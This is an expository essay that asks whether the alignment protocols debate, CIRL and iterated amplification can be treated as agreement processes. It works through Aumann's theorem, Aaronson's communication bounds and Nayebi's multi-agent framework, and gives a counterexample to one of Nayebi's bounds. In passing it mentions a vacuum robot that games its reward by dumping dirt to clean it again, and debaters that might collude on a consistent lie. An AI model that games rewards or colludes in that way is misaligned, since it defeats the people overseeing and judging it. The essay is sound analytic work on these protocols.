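# Common formal frameworks for AI alignment protocols: can debate, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and iterated amplification be treated as forms of agreement?

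## What an alignment protocol is, and what it takes for one formalism to cover several

An alignment protocol is a fixed procedure of messages, choices and rewards between people and AI systems, intended to make the AI's output match what the people want. Three of the best-known are debate, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and iterated amplification. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats all three as special cases of a single process, in which agents exchange messages until their expectations match. Whether that is right depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what counts as a special case.

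The protocols start from the same problem, which is that one party knows something the other needs but cannot simply state it and be believed. Sometimes the AI has the knowledge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes people's true preferences as a function from situations to the right responses, which is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. When the AI gives a response, people cannot check it by computing the function themselves. In other cases, the person has the knowledge but states it badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and so does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. The paper uses both to explain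 why a robot should not treat a stated goal as the whole of what a person wants.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and the hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

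CIRL is a game between a person and a robot in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person initially knows what it is. The robot learns about the reward from what the person does, and the person gains by teaching the robot.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification. In this method, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of a model and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answers directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved model.

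### The basic terms, on one example

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali, whose passport may not arrive in time for Bali. A *state* is one complete way things might be, as far as the decision goes. The two states here are that the passport arrives in time and that it does not. Her *prior* is the probability she gives each state before she learns more, say one half. Suppose a Bali trip is worth 1 to her if the passport arrives in time and 0 if it does not, while Alaska is worth 0.6 either way. Her expectation for Bali, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5, so she should choose Alaska.

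A *message* is anything another party conveys to her. A clerk at the passport office tells her it should be fine. Clerks say this in 90% of cases where the passport arrives and in 30% of cases where it doesn't. Her *posterior*, the probability she holds after the message, follows from Bayes' rule: 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. Her expectation for Bali is now 0.75, so she should switch.

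Those percentages apply to a clerk with nothing at stake. A travel agent who earns a commission on trips to Bali would say "it should be fine" in either state, so hearing it from him would leave the traveller's probability at one half. The information a message conveys therefore depends on what its sender stands to gain, which is why protocols specify rewards as well as messages.

Two travel agents competing for a single commission play a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one gains, the other loses. If the traveller's adviser is instead a friend who will share the holiday and enjoy it exactly as much as she does, the two play a *cooperative game*, in which both receive the same payoff. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the traveller can correctly rank any two destinations, and the second agent speaks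 after hearing the first. Then the first agent can win only by naming the best destination, because the second would beat any other choice by naming a better one. This result depends heavily on the traveller ranking correctly. For example, she may rank Bali first until someone reminds her about the passport. Real debates have to run long enough for such flaws to surface.

### Five questions for a translation

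To translate a protocol into a framework is to say which object in the framework stands for each part of the protocol. This can be too easy. Almost any dealings between people and machines fit the description "agents exchange messages and update their beliefs". A protocol is a special case of a framework, in the sense that matters here, only if the translation leaves its success condition, incentives and guarantees intact. Five questions test for that:

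1. Who takes part, and what does each party know?
2. Which messages may the parties send, and what do the messages cost?
3. What counts as success?
4. What does each party receive its reward for?
5. Which theorems carry over?

The protocols' participants differ more than the shared vocabulary suggests. *The Oversight Game* (2025) contrasts debate, in which two AI systems play and the human is a passive judge, with games such as CIRL, in which the human is an active strategic player. Removing a participant also changes the results. Debate with only one debater becomes consultancy, in which a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. What each participant knows matters just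 as much. In the experiments that *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reviews, debate helped when the AI knew something the judge did not, but had little benefit once that gap was gone. Translating debate into a formalism that gives everyone the same information could therefore remove the condition under which debate helps.

The protocols also constrain communication differently, so a count of messages measures something different in each. Debaters make short statements up to a limit. CIRL has no separate channel for talk. Each party sees the other's actions, and a person who performs a task in an instructive way rather than the most efficient way gives up some reward. In amplification the person's attention is scarce, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict how the person would split questions and combine answers.

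A debate succeeds if the judge reaches the right verdict, and a CIRL game succeeds if the person and the AI earn the highest expected reward by the person's own standard. Amplification aims for a model that approximates what an enormous team of copies of the person would answer. On its face, none of these defines success as two parties' expectations being close together. Even within debate, the target is open to dispute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can produce the correct verdict from locally accurate statements without controlling what else the transcript conveys to the judge.

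Lechner and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a translation between protocols must preserve rewards. They study a long series of debates in which the debaters do not know in advance how the judge decides, and they count a mistake whenever the proposed answer differs from the true one. For some problems, debaters who compete can never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate under the same rules of speech learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Irving and colleagues had warned against the cooperative version because, without an independent definition of honesty, two debaters who both earn reward for seeming honest could collude on a consistent lie. The positions are compatible because Lechner and colleagues assume debaters whose real aim is to make few mistakes. No one in their protocol observes the number of mistakes, so a designer could not directly reward debaters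 for keeping it low.

A theorem proved in one setting applies in another only if its assumptions hold there, and similarity between the settings is a poor guide to whether they do. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, and if k of those answers are wrong, a good learner's mistakes exceed k only by a term that grows more slowly than k. Learning through debate looks similar, except that the debaters see the judge's verdict and never the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues show that the guarantee fails because of this difference. For any constant d above 1, there are problems that can be learned with d mistakes when the judge is perfect, but on which k misjudged rounds force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k.

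A framework that recorded only which problems each protocol can solve would also miss differences in the strength of their guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a debate protocol for the same class of problems as an earlier one, prover-estimator debate. In the new protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does, and the guarantee holds for every question. Prover-estimator debate offers only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the opponent has some winning reply to each dishonest strategy a debater might commit to, though that reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways. Its guarantee holds on average over questions.

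### Which bounds transfer

Results about how much work a procedure takes are either upper bounds or worst-case lower bounds. An upper bound is an amount of work that is always enough. A worst-case lower bound is an amount that at least one instance of the problem requires, whatever the method.

Sorting shows how differently upper and lower bounds carry over to special cases. A thousand different numbers can stand in 1000! orders. Each comparison of two numbers has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders, and a method that always works needs at least 8,530 comparisons. For n numbers, this minimum grows as n log n. If the thousand items are instead bits, and a comparison returns "less", "equal" or "greater", then 999 comparisons are enough, because comparing every other bit with the first separates the zeros from the ones. The upper bound for general sorting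 still holds, since a method that sorts any list in about n log n comparisons also sorts bits, but the lower bound does not, because it depends on lists with many different values. Between these extremes, the number of comparisons needed falls gradually as the values become less varied. *New Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Sequential-Access Data Compression* (2009) cites a method by Munro and Spira that needs about nH comparisons plus a term proportional to n, where H, the entropy, measures how varied the values are. H is log n when all values differ and at most 1 for bits.

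A CIRL game, to take an example from alignment, belongs to a class of planning problems called decentralised partially observed Markov decision processes, in which several actors with private information work towards a common reward. Known algorithms for the general class take doubly exponential time, and its worst cases are provably very hard. Actors in the general class may each build up a private history of observations, but in CIRL the only private information is the person's reward, which is fixed from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a planning problem for one actor, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and possible reward. The general lower bound does not apply to this special case, which is exponentially easier, though they note that it may still be very challenging.

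Protocols restrict the permitted moves as well as the tasks, a complication that the sorting example does not show. Restricting the tasks can make a problem easier, but restricting the moves can only make it harder. A lower bound that covers every possible procedure therefore also covers a restrictive protocol, as long as the protocol still has to handle the hard task. An upper bound transfers only if the protocol permits the moves that achieve it. For example, an algorithm in which agents broadcast their exact expectations gives no bound for a debate whose participants may only make short statements to a judge.

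Some lower bounds hold for individual claims, so moving to a narrower class of claims does not avoid them if the claim is still in it. Li and colleagues prove one such bound for a protocol in which a debater, Alice, breaks a claim into sub-claims and her opponent, Bob, picks one to pursue. This repeats for d levels, until a person judges the last sub-claim directly. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support an assumption, when in truth no majority does. Then she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random paper from those she counts as supporting has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. The inverse of that chance, here 4, is the sensitivity ρ of her decomposition. If the best available decomposition of a claim has sensitivity ρ at every level, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries to human judgement to find the flaw with reasonable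 probability. The result assumes that human judgement is a black box, which a protocol can consult but not look inside.

### What a common framework is for

The most modest use of a common framework is to compare assumptions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, did this for the ways a robot can learn a person's goals. They treat demonstrations, comparisons, pushing the robot away and even switching it off as choices the person makes, often implicitly, in light of the reward she wants. They use the formalism to survey existing methods and suggest it as a recipe for interpreting new kinds of feedback. Nayebi similarly compares alignment frameworks by whether they require a common prior (the assumption that all agents start from the same probabilities), tolerate noisy messages or handle several objectives at once. Such a comparison can be useful even if some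 of the frameworks turn out not to be special cases of his.

Transferring theorems between protocols requires more. Irving and colleagues observe that debate and amplification match two definitions of the same complexity class, PSPACE, which contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the question. Debate corresponds to adversarial games of polynomial length and amplification to recursion of polynomial depth, so in theory the two should have similar power. This equivalence concerns only which questions ideal versions of the protocols can answer. It omits what Christiano and colleagues consider the largest conceptual difference, which is that in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas in debate a debater with a stake in the outcome answers it.

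The most ambitious use of a common formalism is to find limits that apply to every protocol. Nayebi claims limits to alignment itself, rather than to particular methods, but his general lower bound is a statement that hard tasks exist. In the version he first gave, in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), each agent holds a whole number from a very large range, and the group must agree on a scaled sum of all the numbers. Debate, CIRL or amplification inherits that limit only if the protocol, once translated into the formalism, must handle a task at least as hard as this one.

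## Aumann's agreement theorem and how many messages agreement takes

Nayebi's framework extends work on when people who talk to each other must end up agreeing. That work began with *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), which proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

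### Knowledge and common knowledge

Aumann illustrates the definitions with four equally likely states, numbered here 1 to 4, and two people, A and B, who each learn something about which state is the true one. A learns only whether it is in {1,2} or in {3,4}. This division of the states into groups whose members she cannot tell apart is her *knowledge partition*, and each group is a *cell*. B's partition is {1,2,3} and {4}. An *event* is a set of states, and A and B each assign a probability to the event E = {1,4}. If the true state is 1, A gives E a probability of 1/2, since one of the two states in her cell is in E, and B gives it 1/3.

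A person knows an event if the event contains her whole cell. In state 1, A knows that B's posterior is 1/3, because it would also be 1/3 in state 2. B knows that A's posterior is 1/2, because it is 1/2 in every state. So each knows the other's posterior, but the two posteriors still differ. However, B cannot rule out state 3. In that state, A could not tell whether the state was 3 or 4, so she would not know whether B's posterior was 1/3 or 1. B therefore does not know that A knows B's posterior.

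An event is common knowledge when A and B both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann shows that a simple construction captures this. It starts with A's cell, adds every cell of B's that overlaps it, then every cell of A's that overlaps the result, and continues until nothing new comes in. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains the final set, P. In the example, the set grows from {1,2} to {1,2,3} and then to all four states. B's posterior is not the same in all four, so it is not common knowledge.

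The construction assumes that A and B know each other's partitions. Aumann argues that this assumption does not make the result less general, because a full description of a state already includes what each person has learned.

### The proof

Let p be the common prior, and suppose it is common knowledge that A's posterior for E is the number a and B's is the number b.

1. A's posterior must equal a in every state in P.
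2. P divides exactly into cells of A's partition. In each such cell C, the posterior is p(E and C) / p(C), so p(E and C) = a × p(C).
3. Adding these equations over all the cells gives p(E and P) = a × p(P).
4. P also divides exactly into cells of B's partition, and B has the same prior, so p(E and P) = b × p(P).
5. Therefore a × p(P) = b × p(P). Since p(P) is greater than zero, a = b.

The common prior matters in step 4, where both people use the same p for E and P. With separate priors, a would be A's probability of E given P and b would be B's, and these could differ. The proof therefore needs less than a full common prior. A and B must give E the same probability once they condition on what is common knowledge, and P must have probability above zero.

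### Agreement by alternating announcements

The theorem establishes what must be true once posteriors are common knowledge, but not how they become common knowledge. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied the simplest procedure, in which two people take turns announcing their current posteriors. In the four-state example, the conversation goes as follows.

| Announcement | What the speaker would announce in each remaining state | States ruled out |
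|---|---|---|
| A: 1/2 | 1/2 in all four states | none |
| B: 1/3 | 1/3 in states 1, 2 and 3; 1 in state 4 | 4 |
| A: 1/2 | 1/2 in states 1 and 2; 0 in state 3 | 3 |
| B: 1/2 | 1/2 in states 1 and 2 | none |

B's announcement of 1/3 rules out state 4, which A had already ruled out for herself. But it changes what she would say in state 3, where she would now know the state and announce 0. B can therefore infer from her second 1/2 that the state is not 3, although he learned nothing from her first 1/2. He is left with states 1 and 2 and moves to 1/2. P has shrunk to {1,2}, and the posteriors are common knowledge and equal.

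In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) restate their general result that such dialogues always end, and that they end in agreement. Every informative announcement splits a cell of the listener's partition, and a finite set of states allows only finitely many splits. Once both people have spoken without splitting a cell, their posteriors are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies.

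This can take many rounds, according to a review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*. Aumann gives an example of why the first exchange may not be enough. Two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. After each has seen some tosses, they announce probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 that the next one will be heads. If each knows that the other saw a single toss, they can work out that the tosses were one head and one tail, and both move to 1/2. But someone who saw three heads and a tail would also announce 2/3, so if neither knows how many tosses the other saw, they have to keep exchanging probabilities.

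People can also agree before they have shared everything relevant, so agreement does not guarantee that the agreed value is accurate. If A and B each see a different one of two fair coins and announce the probability that the coins match, both say 1/2 and the dialogue ends, though they could have found the answer by telling each other what they saw.

All of this assumes honest speakers. Aumann says that posteriors become common knowledge when two people tell each other their posteriors "and trust each other", but the theorem gives them no reason to be honest. To translate debate into this theory, we would need something else to make the announcements honest.

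### How many messages are enough

Aaronson found in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that the conversation needed to reach agreement need not be long. He had expected that it could be absurdly long, and that this would explain why honest, rational people disagree.

Aaronson's result covers any quantity f that takes a value between 0 and 1 in each state. An event is the special case in which f is 1 inside the event and 0 outside it. A and B reach (ε, δ)-agreement when their expectations of f differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, according to their common prior. If they take turns announcing their expectations, they reach it within 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. For ε = δ = 1/4, the limit is 64 messages. Aaronson remarks that the world would be very different if any two people could agree this closely about rising sea levels after an hour's conversation.

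The proof tracks the square of each agent's expectation, averaged over all states. More information spreads an agent's expectations out towards 0 and 1, which raises this average. When A announces her expectation, B combines it with what he already knows, and his average then exceeds hers by exactly the average squared gap between their expectations. Until they reach (ε, δ)-agreement, that gap is larger than ε with probability above δ, so each message leaves the listener's average more than δε² above the speaker's. Since the average can never exceed 1, there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

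In the four-state example, A's average square starts at 1/4. B's is 1/3 after her first announcement, hers is 3/8 after his reply, and his is also 3/8 after her second announcement. The increases are 1/12, 1/24 and then 0, and by then no gap remains in any state.

The exact equality between the rise and the squared gap depends on a fact that Aaronson credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Once A has told B her expectation, her best guess of B's next expectation is the number she just announced. Suppose B gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and A replies that she would say 90%. She should then expect B's next estimate to be 90% on average. An ordinary person might hope to move him only to 10% or 15%, which suggests that the theory is far from describing human conversation.

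The bound is surprising because parties who know more normally have to communicate more. If two parties hold n bits each, they generally have to exchange on the order of n bits to estimate a random function of all the bits to within 1/10. Aaronson's agents do not have to exchange that many because they only have to agree with each other, whether or not they are right.

The guarantee has two limits. First, the probability 1 − δ is calculated from the agents' shared prior. Agreement may take far longer in states they consider very unlikely, and if the prior is badly wrong, those may be the states that occur. Aaronson conjectures that for some problems, every protocol needs on the order of n bits to produce agreement in all states. Second, the theorem guarantees agreement at some step, but not that it will last. Aaronson notes that agents may nearly agree for many steps and then disagree violently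 at the next.

### Coarse messages, and better protocols

An exact expectation is a real number and might take any number of bits to send. To show that the bound holds even with short messages, Aaronson imagines an onlooker, Charlie, who has the same prior as A and B and hears every message but has no information of his own. A and B can both calculate Charlie's expectation. The speaker says "high" if her expectation is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise, which takes two bits. If A and B differ by more than ε, at least one of them differs from Charlie by more than ε/2 and so still has something informative to say. The number of messages remains O(1/(δε²)), meaning at most a constant times 1/(δε²). The constant in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce.

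*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) instead measures disagreement by the average squared gap, and restates both results as bounds of O(1/ε) steps for exact announcements and O(1/ε) bits for coarse ones. The two versions are much the same, because an average squared gap of δε² means the gap exceeds ε with probability at most δ.

These are upper bounds, and the lower bounds are much weaker. Aaronson constructs a problem in which alternating announcements take almost 1/ε² messages, because each announcement reveals one bit that settles the current disagreement and creates a new one of the same size. But a different protocol solves the same problem with one message from each agent, whose length does not depend on ε. Each agent sends a list of bits, adding more noise to later bits, so that the information fades out gradually and no large disagreement remains. For protocols in general, the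 best lower bound he could prove was on the order of log(1/ε) bits. The need for about 1/ε² messages may therefore come from having agents announce their expectations, rather than from agreement itself.

### Agents with limited computation

So far the agents have had unlimited computing power. If a state takes 10,000 bits to describe, there may be 2^10,000 states, and no one can average over them.

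Hanson introduced the *Bayesian wannabe* to deal with this. A wannabe has limited computing power but can still make sense of what its expectations would be if it had enough. As Aaronson reports, Hanson showed that under certain assumptions, if two wannabes agree to disagree about f, they must also disagree about some quantity that does not depend on the state of the world. Such a disagreement, like one between two people over the answer to a long sum, cannot come from different information about the world. Hanson's result does not include a procedure by which wannabes who agree on all such quantities could come to agree about f, and Aaronson set out to supply one.

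Part of the difficulty is defining the problem, because two wannabes could ignore all their evidence, both say 1/3 and agree at once. Aaronson therefore asks that they imitate perfect Bayesians so well that a referee with unlimited computing power, who knows the true state and reads the whole transcript, can hardly tell the difference. He lets them calculate f in any given state and draw random states from those that either agent considers possible before the conversation starts.

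Random samples give only an approximate expectation, so if the exact value lies close to the boundary between two messages, a tiny error would change what the agent says. Aaronson has the agents add a little random noise to every announcement, which hides small errors. With this noise, perfect Bayesians still agree within 2/(δε²) messages. To imitate them, A samples states that fit her information. For each of these, she samples states that B would consider possible, then for each of those, states that A would consider possible, and so on, with one level for every message in the conversation.

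The computation this requires does not grow with the number of bits in a state, provided that the two tools still take little computation. It does grow exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε = δ = 1/2, a conversation of at most 16 messages requires more than 2^36,864 uses of the tools, so nobody could run the procedure as it stands. Aaronson expects that better analysis would reduce this number. He also points out that real agents can probably draw samples that take account of what they have already heard, which his proof does not allow.

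### Without a common prior

Aaronson had ruled out the need for long conversations as the explanation for disagreement and weakened the case for limited computation. He concluded that the common prior was the assumption to give up. He says that children who go to Sunday school are not updating a shared prior over possible religions. Aumann had cited the opposite view, from the economist John Harsanyi, that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

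Without a common prior, A and B can end up disagreeing, as a small change to the four-state example shows. Suppose that when B cannot tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart, he considers state 1 twice as likely as each of the others. A still treats the states within each of her cells as equally likely, and the true state is again 1. A announces 1/2. B's posterior for E is now also 1/2, so he announces the same, and they seem to agree. But B's announcement rules out state 4, and when A then repeats 1/2, that rules out state 3. B is left with states 1 and 2 and moves to 2/3, while A stays at 1/2. Each now knows exactly what the other knows, so no further announcement can change either posterior. In *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022) give a criterion for concluding from the record of a dialogue alone that two agents have no common prior.

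In this example, A's posteriors make states 1 and 2 equally likely and B's make state 1 twice as likely as state 2, so no single prior can produce both. *How common are common priors?* (Hellman and Samet, 2012) gives the general condition. It uses chains of states in which each neighbouring pair shares a cell of one of the agents. Multiplying that agent's probability ratios for each pair along the chain gives a ratio between the first and last states. If the agents give positive probability to every state in their cells, and such chains connect all the states, a common prior exists exactly when every chain between the same two states gives the same ratio.

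Whether chains can conflict depends only on the partitions. If two agents' partitions connect all n states, they have at most n + 1 cells between them. Hellman and Samet call the partitions *tight* if they have exactly n + 1 cells, in which case every combination of posteriors fits some common prior. With fewer cells, only exceptional combinations fit, and an arbitrarily small change to the posteriors can destroy the fit. A and B have four cells for four states, so their partitions are not tight. If B could also tell state 1 from states 2 and 3, they would have five cells. Suppose A then considered states 1 and 2 equally likely and state 4 three times as likely as state 3, while B considered state 2 twice as likely as state 3. The prior 2/8, 2/8, 1/8, 3/8 would fit these posteriors.

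Private information is usually modelled by taking the states to be all the combinations of what each agent might privately know. Hellman and Samet show that, apart from trivial cases, partitions of this kind are never tight, so posteriors chosen without a common prior in mind will almost never be consistent with one.

The agents do not need to start with the same prior, however. *Almost Common Priors* (Hellman, 2013) gives an example with eight states in which two agents begin with different priors, learn different things, and end up with posteriors that are uniform within every cell. A uniform prior would have led to the same posteriors, so Aumann's theorem still applies to these agents.

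When no common prior fits, Hellman measures how far the agents are from having one. Each agent has a set of priors that would produce that agent's posteriors. With two agents, the *prior distance* is half the smallest sum of absolute differences, across the states, between a prior in one set and a prior in the other. For A and B in the modified example, the closest pair is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so the distance is 0.1. If chains connect all the states, then posteriors for an event that are common knowledge can differ by at most the prior distance. The prior distance also limits betting. If it is below one in a billion, two people may have to stake billions of dollars in some states for it to be common knowledge that both expect to gain more than a few pennies from a bet.

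Hellman also shows that new information can only reduce the prior distance, and that once cells have been split enough, the agents must have a common prior. Nayebi builds on this in his extension to many agents and objectives. The agents first exchange messages until they have a common prior, then follow Aaronson's procedure.

But a common prior that arises this way may give no weight to the true state. When the modified dialogue ends, both partitions are {1,2}, {3} and {4}. A prior that puts all its weight on state 3 fits every posterior of both agents, so the prior distance over the whole state space has fallen to zero. Yet in states 1 and 2 the agents' posteriors stay at 1/2 and 2/3. Aumann's theorem does not apply there, because step 5 of the proof requires p(P) to be above zero, and this prior makes it zero. Within {1,2}, the prior distance is 1/6, equal to the remaining disagreement.

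Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, describe a more extreme case. Both agents start out certain of the same state, d, so they have a common prior. In a state to which this prior assigns probability zero, one agent can be certain of an event and the other certain that it is false, while both are certain that they disagree in this way. The usual rule for updating would divide by zero in that state, so it doesn't constrain what they believe there.

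Their theorem replaces the single prior with a separate probability distribution for each piece of information an agent might receive, subject to rules that keep these distributions consistent. It therefore covers several relaxations of Aumann's theorem that earlier authors had studied separately, including information that does not form a partition and events with zero probability. Agreement follows if the agents are certain of their own probabilities, if whatever an agent is certain of counts as part of that agent's information, and if the two agents have the same probabilities given the smallest body of information around the true state that is available to both. The third condition replaces the common prior, and for partitions it concerns the same set P as in Aumann's proof. A and B fail it at the end of the modified dialogue because both know that the state is 1 or 2 but they give those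 two states different probabilities.

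## The ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement framework

Aaronson's bound on the length of a conversation applies to one quantity at a time and assumes that the agents share a common prior. Nayebi extends it to several quantities and to agents who start from different priors. He treats alignment as the problem of getting people and AI systems to reach this kind of agreement.

### The definition

In ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement, M is the number of objectives and N is the number of agents, who may be people or AI systems. The tolerances ε and δ have the same roles as in Aaronson's (ε, δ)-agreement.

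Each objective j has its own finite set of states and a function f_j that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. Nayebi illustrates this with AI assistants trained on human feedback. The objectives are helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy, and the agents are human raters and AI systems. A state is a prompt and the assistant's response, including any tool use. The messages are ratings, choices between two answers and safety flags.

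All the agents share the same f_j, so they can disagree about which state is the true one but not about how good a given state is. If a person and an AI system have different ideas of what is valuable, a translation into the framework has to define each state to include what the person wants as well as what the world is like.

Restricting functions to values between 0 and 1 excludes nothing, because any function on a finite set of states can be rescaled to fit. But rescaling changes how large a difference ε allows on the original scale. Suppose ordinary answers differ in value by at most 1, and a disaster is a million worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary answers differ by at most about a millionth, so for any practical ε the agents count as agreeing about them, regardless of how each agent ranks them.

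Close expectations also need not lead to the same decision. If the traveller from the first section expects 0.61 from Bali and her friend expects 0.59, they agree for ε = 0.05, but she prefers Bali to an Alaska trip worth 0.6 and he does not. Nayebi suggests handling such cases by setting f to 1 when an action is the best one and 0 otherwise. If f is defined this way for each state, they will roughly agree on the probability that Bali is the better choice, but that probability does not determine where they should go. With a 55% chance that the passport arrives, Bali is probably the better destination, yet Alaska has the higher expected value.

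Each agent starts with a prior and a knowledge partition for every objective, and all the partitions are common knowledge. In each round, the agents broadcast their current expectations of f_j, and each listener splits cells of her partition according to what she has learned. After T rounds, the agents have reached ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement if, for every objective j and every pair of agents i and k,

Pr( |i's expectation of f_j − k's expectation of f_j| ≤ ε_j ) > 1 − δ_j.

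Each expectation in this formula is taken under the agent's own prior, given what that agent knows after T rounds. The tolerances ε_j and δ_j can differ between objectives.

Nayebi uses a prior distance ν to measure how far apart the agents are at the start. When each agent has a single prior, ν is the absolute difference between two agents' probabilities for a state, summed over all states. If one agent gives two states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, then ν is 1.6. This is twice the value on Hellman's scale.

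### The two-stage algorithm

For each objective, the algorithm works as follows.

1. The agents send their current expectations and split their cells according to what they hear.
2. After each round, a procedure checks whether some single prior would produce every agent's current posteriors. If there is none, the agents go back to step 1.
3. If there is one, they all adopt it. No one has to change her mind at this point, because the new prior reproduces the posteriors she already holds.
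4. The agents then follow Aaronson's procedure, which a common prior makes possible, until their expectations are close enough.

Some agents may be able to talk only to their neighbours, so messages travel outwards from one agent along a tree of connections and back inwards along another. In the worst case, the agents form a ring, and reaching everyone takes a number of messages proportional to N.

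Nayebi proves that agreement takes at most O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages, where D is the number of states in the largest task and ε is the smallest of the tolerances. The first term bounds the messages needed for steps 1 to 3. A partition of D states has at most D cells, and every split adds at least one cell, so N agents can make fewer than ND splits in total. Nayebi argues that as long as the agents disagree, at least one agent's partition splits in every O(N) messages. The agents therefore have a common prior after O(N²D) messages, by an extension of Hellman's result.

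The second term counts the messages needed for step 4. By Aaronson's result for N agents, as Nayebi uses it, each pair agrees after a number of messages proportional to N³/(εδ)² when the agents form a ring. All pairs must agree at once, and there are fewer than N² of them, so it is enough for each to fail with probability at most δ/N². Substituting this for δ changes N³ to N⁷. Similarly, each of the M objectives may fail with probability at most δ/M, which multiplies the count by M². Going through all M objectives raises this factor to M³.

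The same bound holds if agents send only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact expectations.

For example, a task that 20 yes-or-no facts describe completely has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states. With one objective, two agents and ε = δ = 0.1, Nayebi's bound is about 1,048,576 + 10,000 messages, leaving out constants, including the powers of N, since N is 2. Aaronson's bound for two agents who share a prior is 1/(δε²), or 1,000. Nearly all of Nayebi's total therefore comes from starting without a common prior. The 10,000 is larger than Aaronson's 1,000 only because Nayebi's formula has δ² where Aaronson's has δ.

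A million messages is far more than the agents need to tell each other everything they know. Each agent can name her cell in at most 20 bits, so 40 bits are enough to give both agents all the information that either has. Their expectations are then equal if they share a prior, but may still differ if they don't, even though they have no information left to exchange.

### Does disagreement always teach someone something?

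The first term of the bound depends on the claim that when agents disagree, at least one of their partitions will soon split. This follows from Aumann's theorem if the agents have a common prior, but Nayebi uses it in the first stage, before they have one.

The following example, which is not Nayebi's, tests the claim. It has two states, one in which the passport arrives in time and one in which it does not. The objective f is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The traveller gives the first state a probability of 0.9, and her friend gives it 0.1. Neither has heard anything from the passport office, so each has a partition with a single cell containing both states.

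The traveller announces 0.9 and her friend announces 0.1. Each would have announced the same number in either state, so neither learns anything about which state is true. Repeating the announcements splits no cells, and their expectations stay 0.8 apart. No single prior produces both 0.9 and 0.1, so the algorithm never leaves its first stage. The agents never reach agreement for any ε below 0.8, although the theorem gives a finite number of messages after which they should. Tolerating a larger δ does not help, because they disagree in both states.

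Neither the AAAI text of Nayebi's paper nor the extended version of July 2025, including its appendices, contains an assumption that excludes this case from the upper bound. A footnote in the extended version even allows for agents with no private information. The lemma about reaching a common prior is stated to hold "with probability 1" over the agents' possible beliefs, which would permit exceptions that depend on a coincidence. This case is not such an exception, because two agents with no private information have a common prior only if they happened to start with the same one.

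One of the lower bounds assumes that the partitions are tight in Hellman and Samet's sense. This would exclude the example, because two agents' partitions of two states can be tight only if they have three cells in total, and the traveller and her friend have two. However, adding this assumption to the upper bound would make the first stage unnecessary, since every combination of posteriors is already consistent with some common prior when partitions are tight.

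The test shows that talking can settle disagreements about something at least one agent has observed. If the friend had telephoned the passport office and found out whether the passport was on its way, he would announce 1 or 0, and the traveller's prior would no longer matter. When neither has observed the fact in question, each agent's relative odds for the remaining states come from that agent's prior alone. Announcements cannot change those odds, but new evidence can, such as seeing whether the passport has arrived by the departure date. A version of the theorem in which the agents keep receiving evidence that distinguishes the states would therefore survive the test, but its first term would count observations as well as messages.

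### Whose probability is 1 − δ?

Aaronson's definition calculates the probability of agreement under the agents' shared prior. In Nayebi's definition, the agents have no shared prior at the start, and the formula does not specify whose probability it uses.

The choice of prior can decide whether the agents have agreed. Suppose two agents both know whether they are facing a routine case or an unusual one. Their expectations are equal in routine cases and 0.8 apart in unusual ones. One agent's prior gives unusual cases a probability of 0.05, and the other's gives them 0.5. With δ = 0.1 and any ε below 0.8, the agents have reached agreement under the first prior but are far from it under the second.

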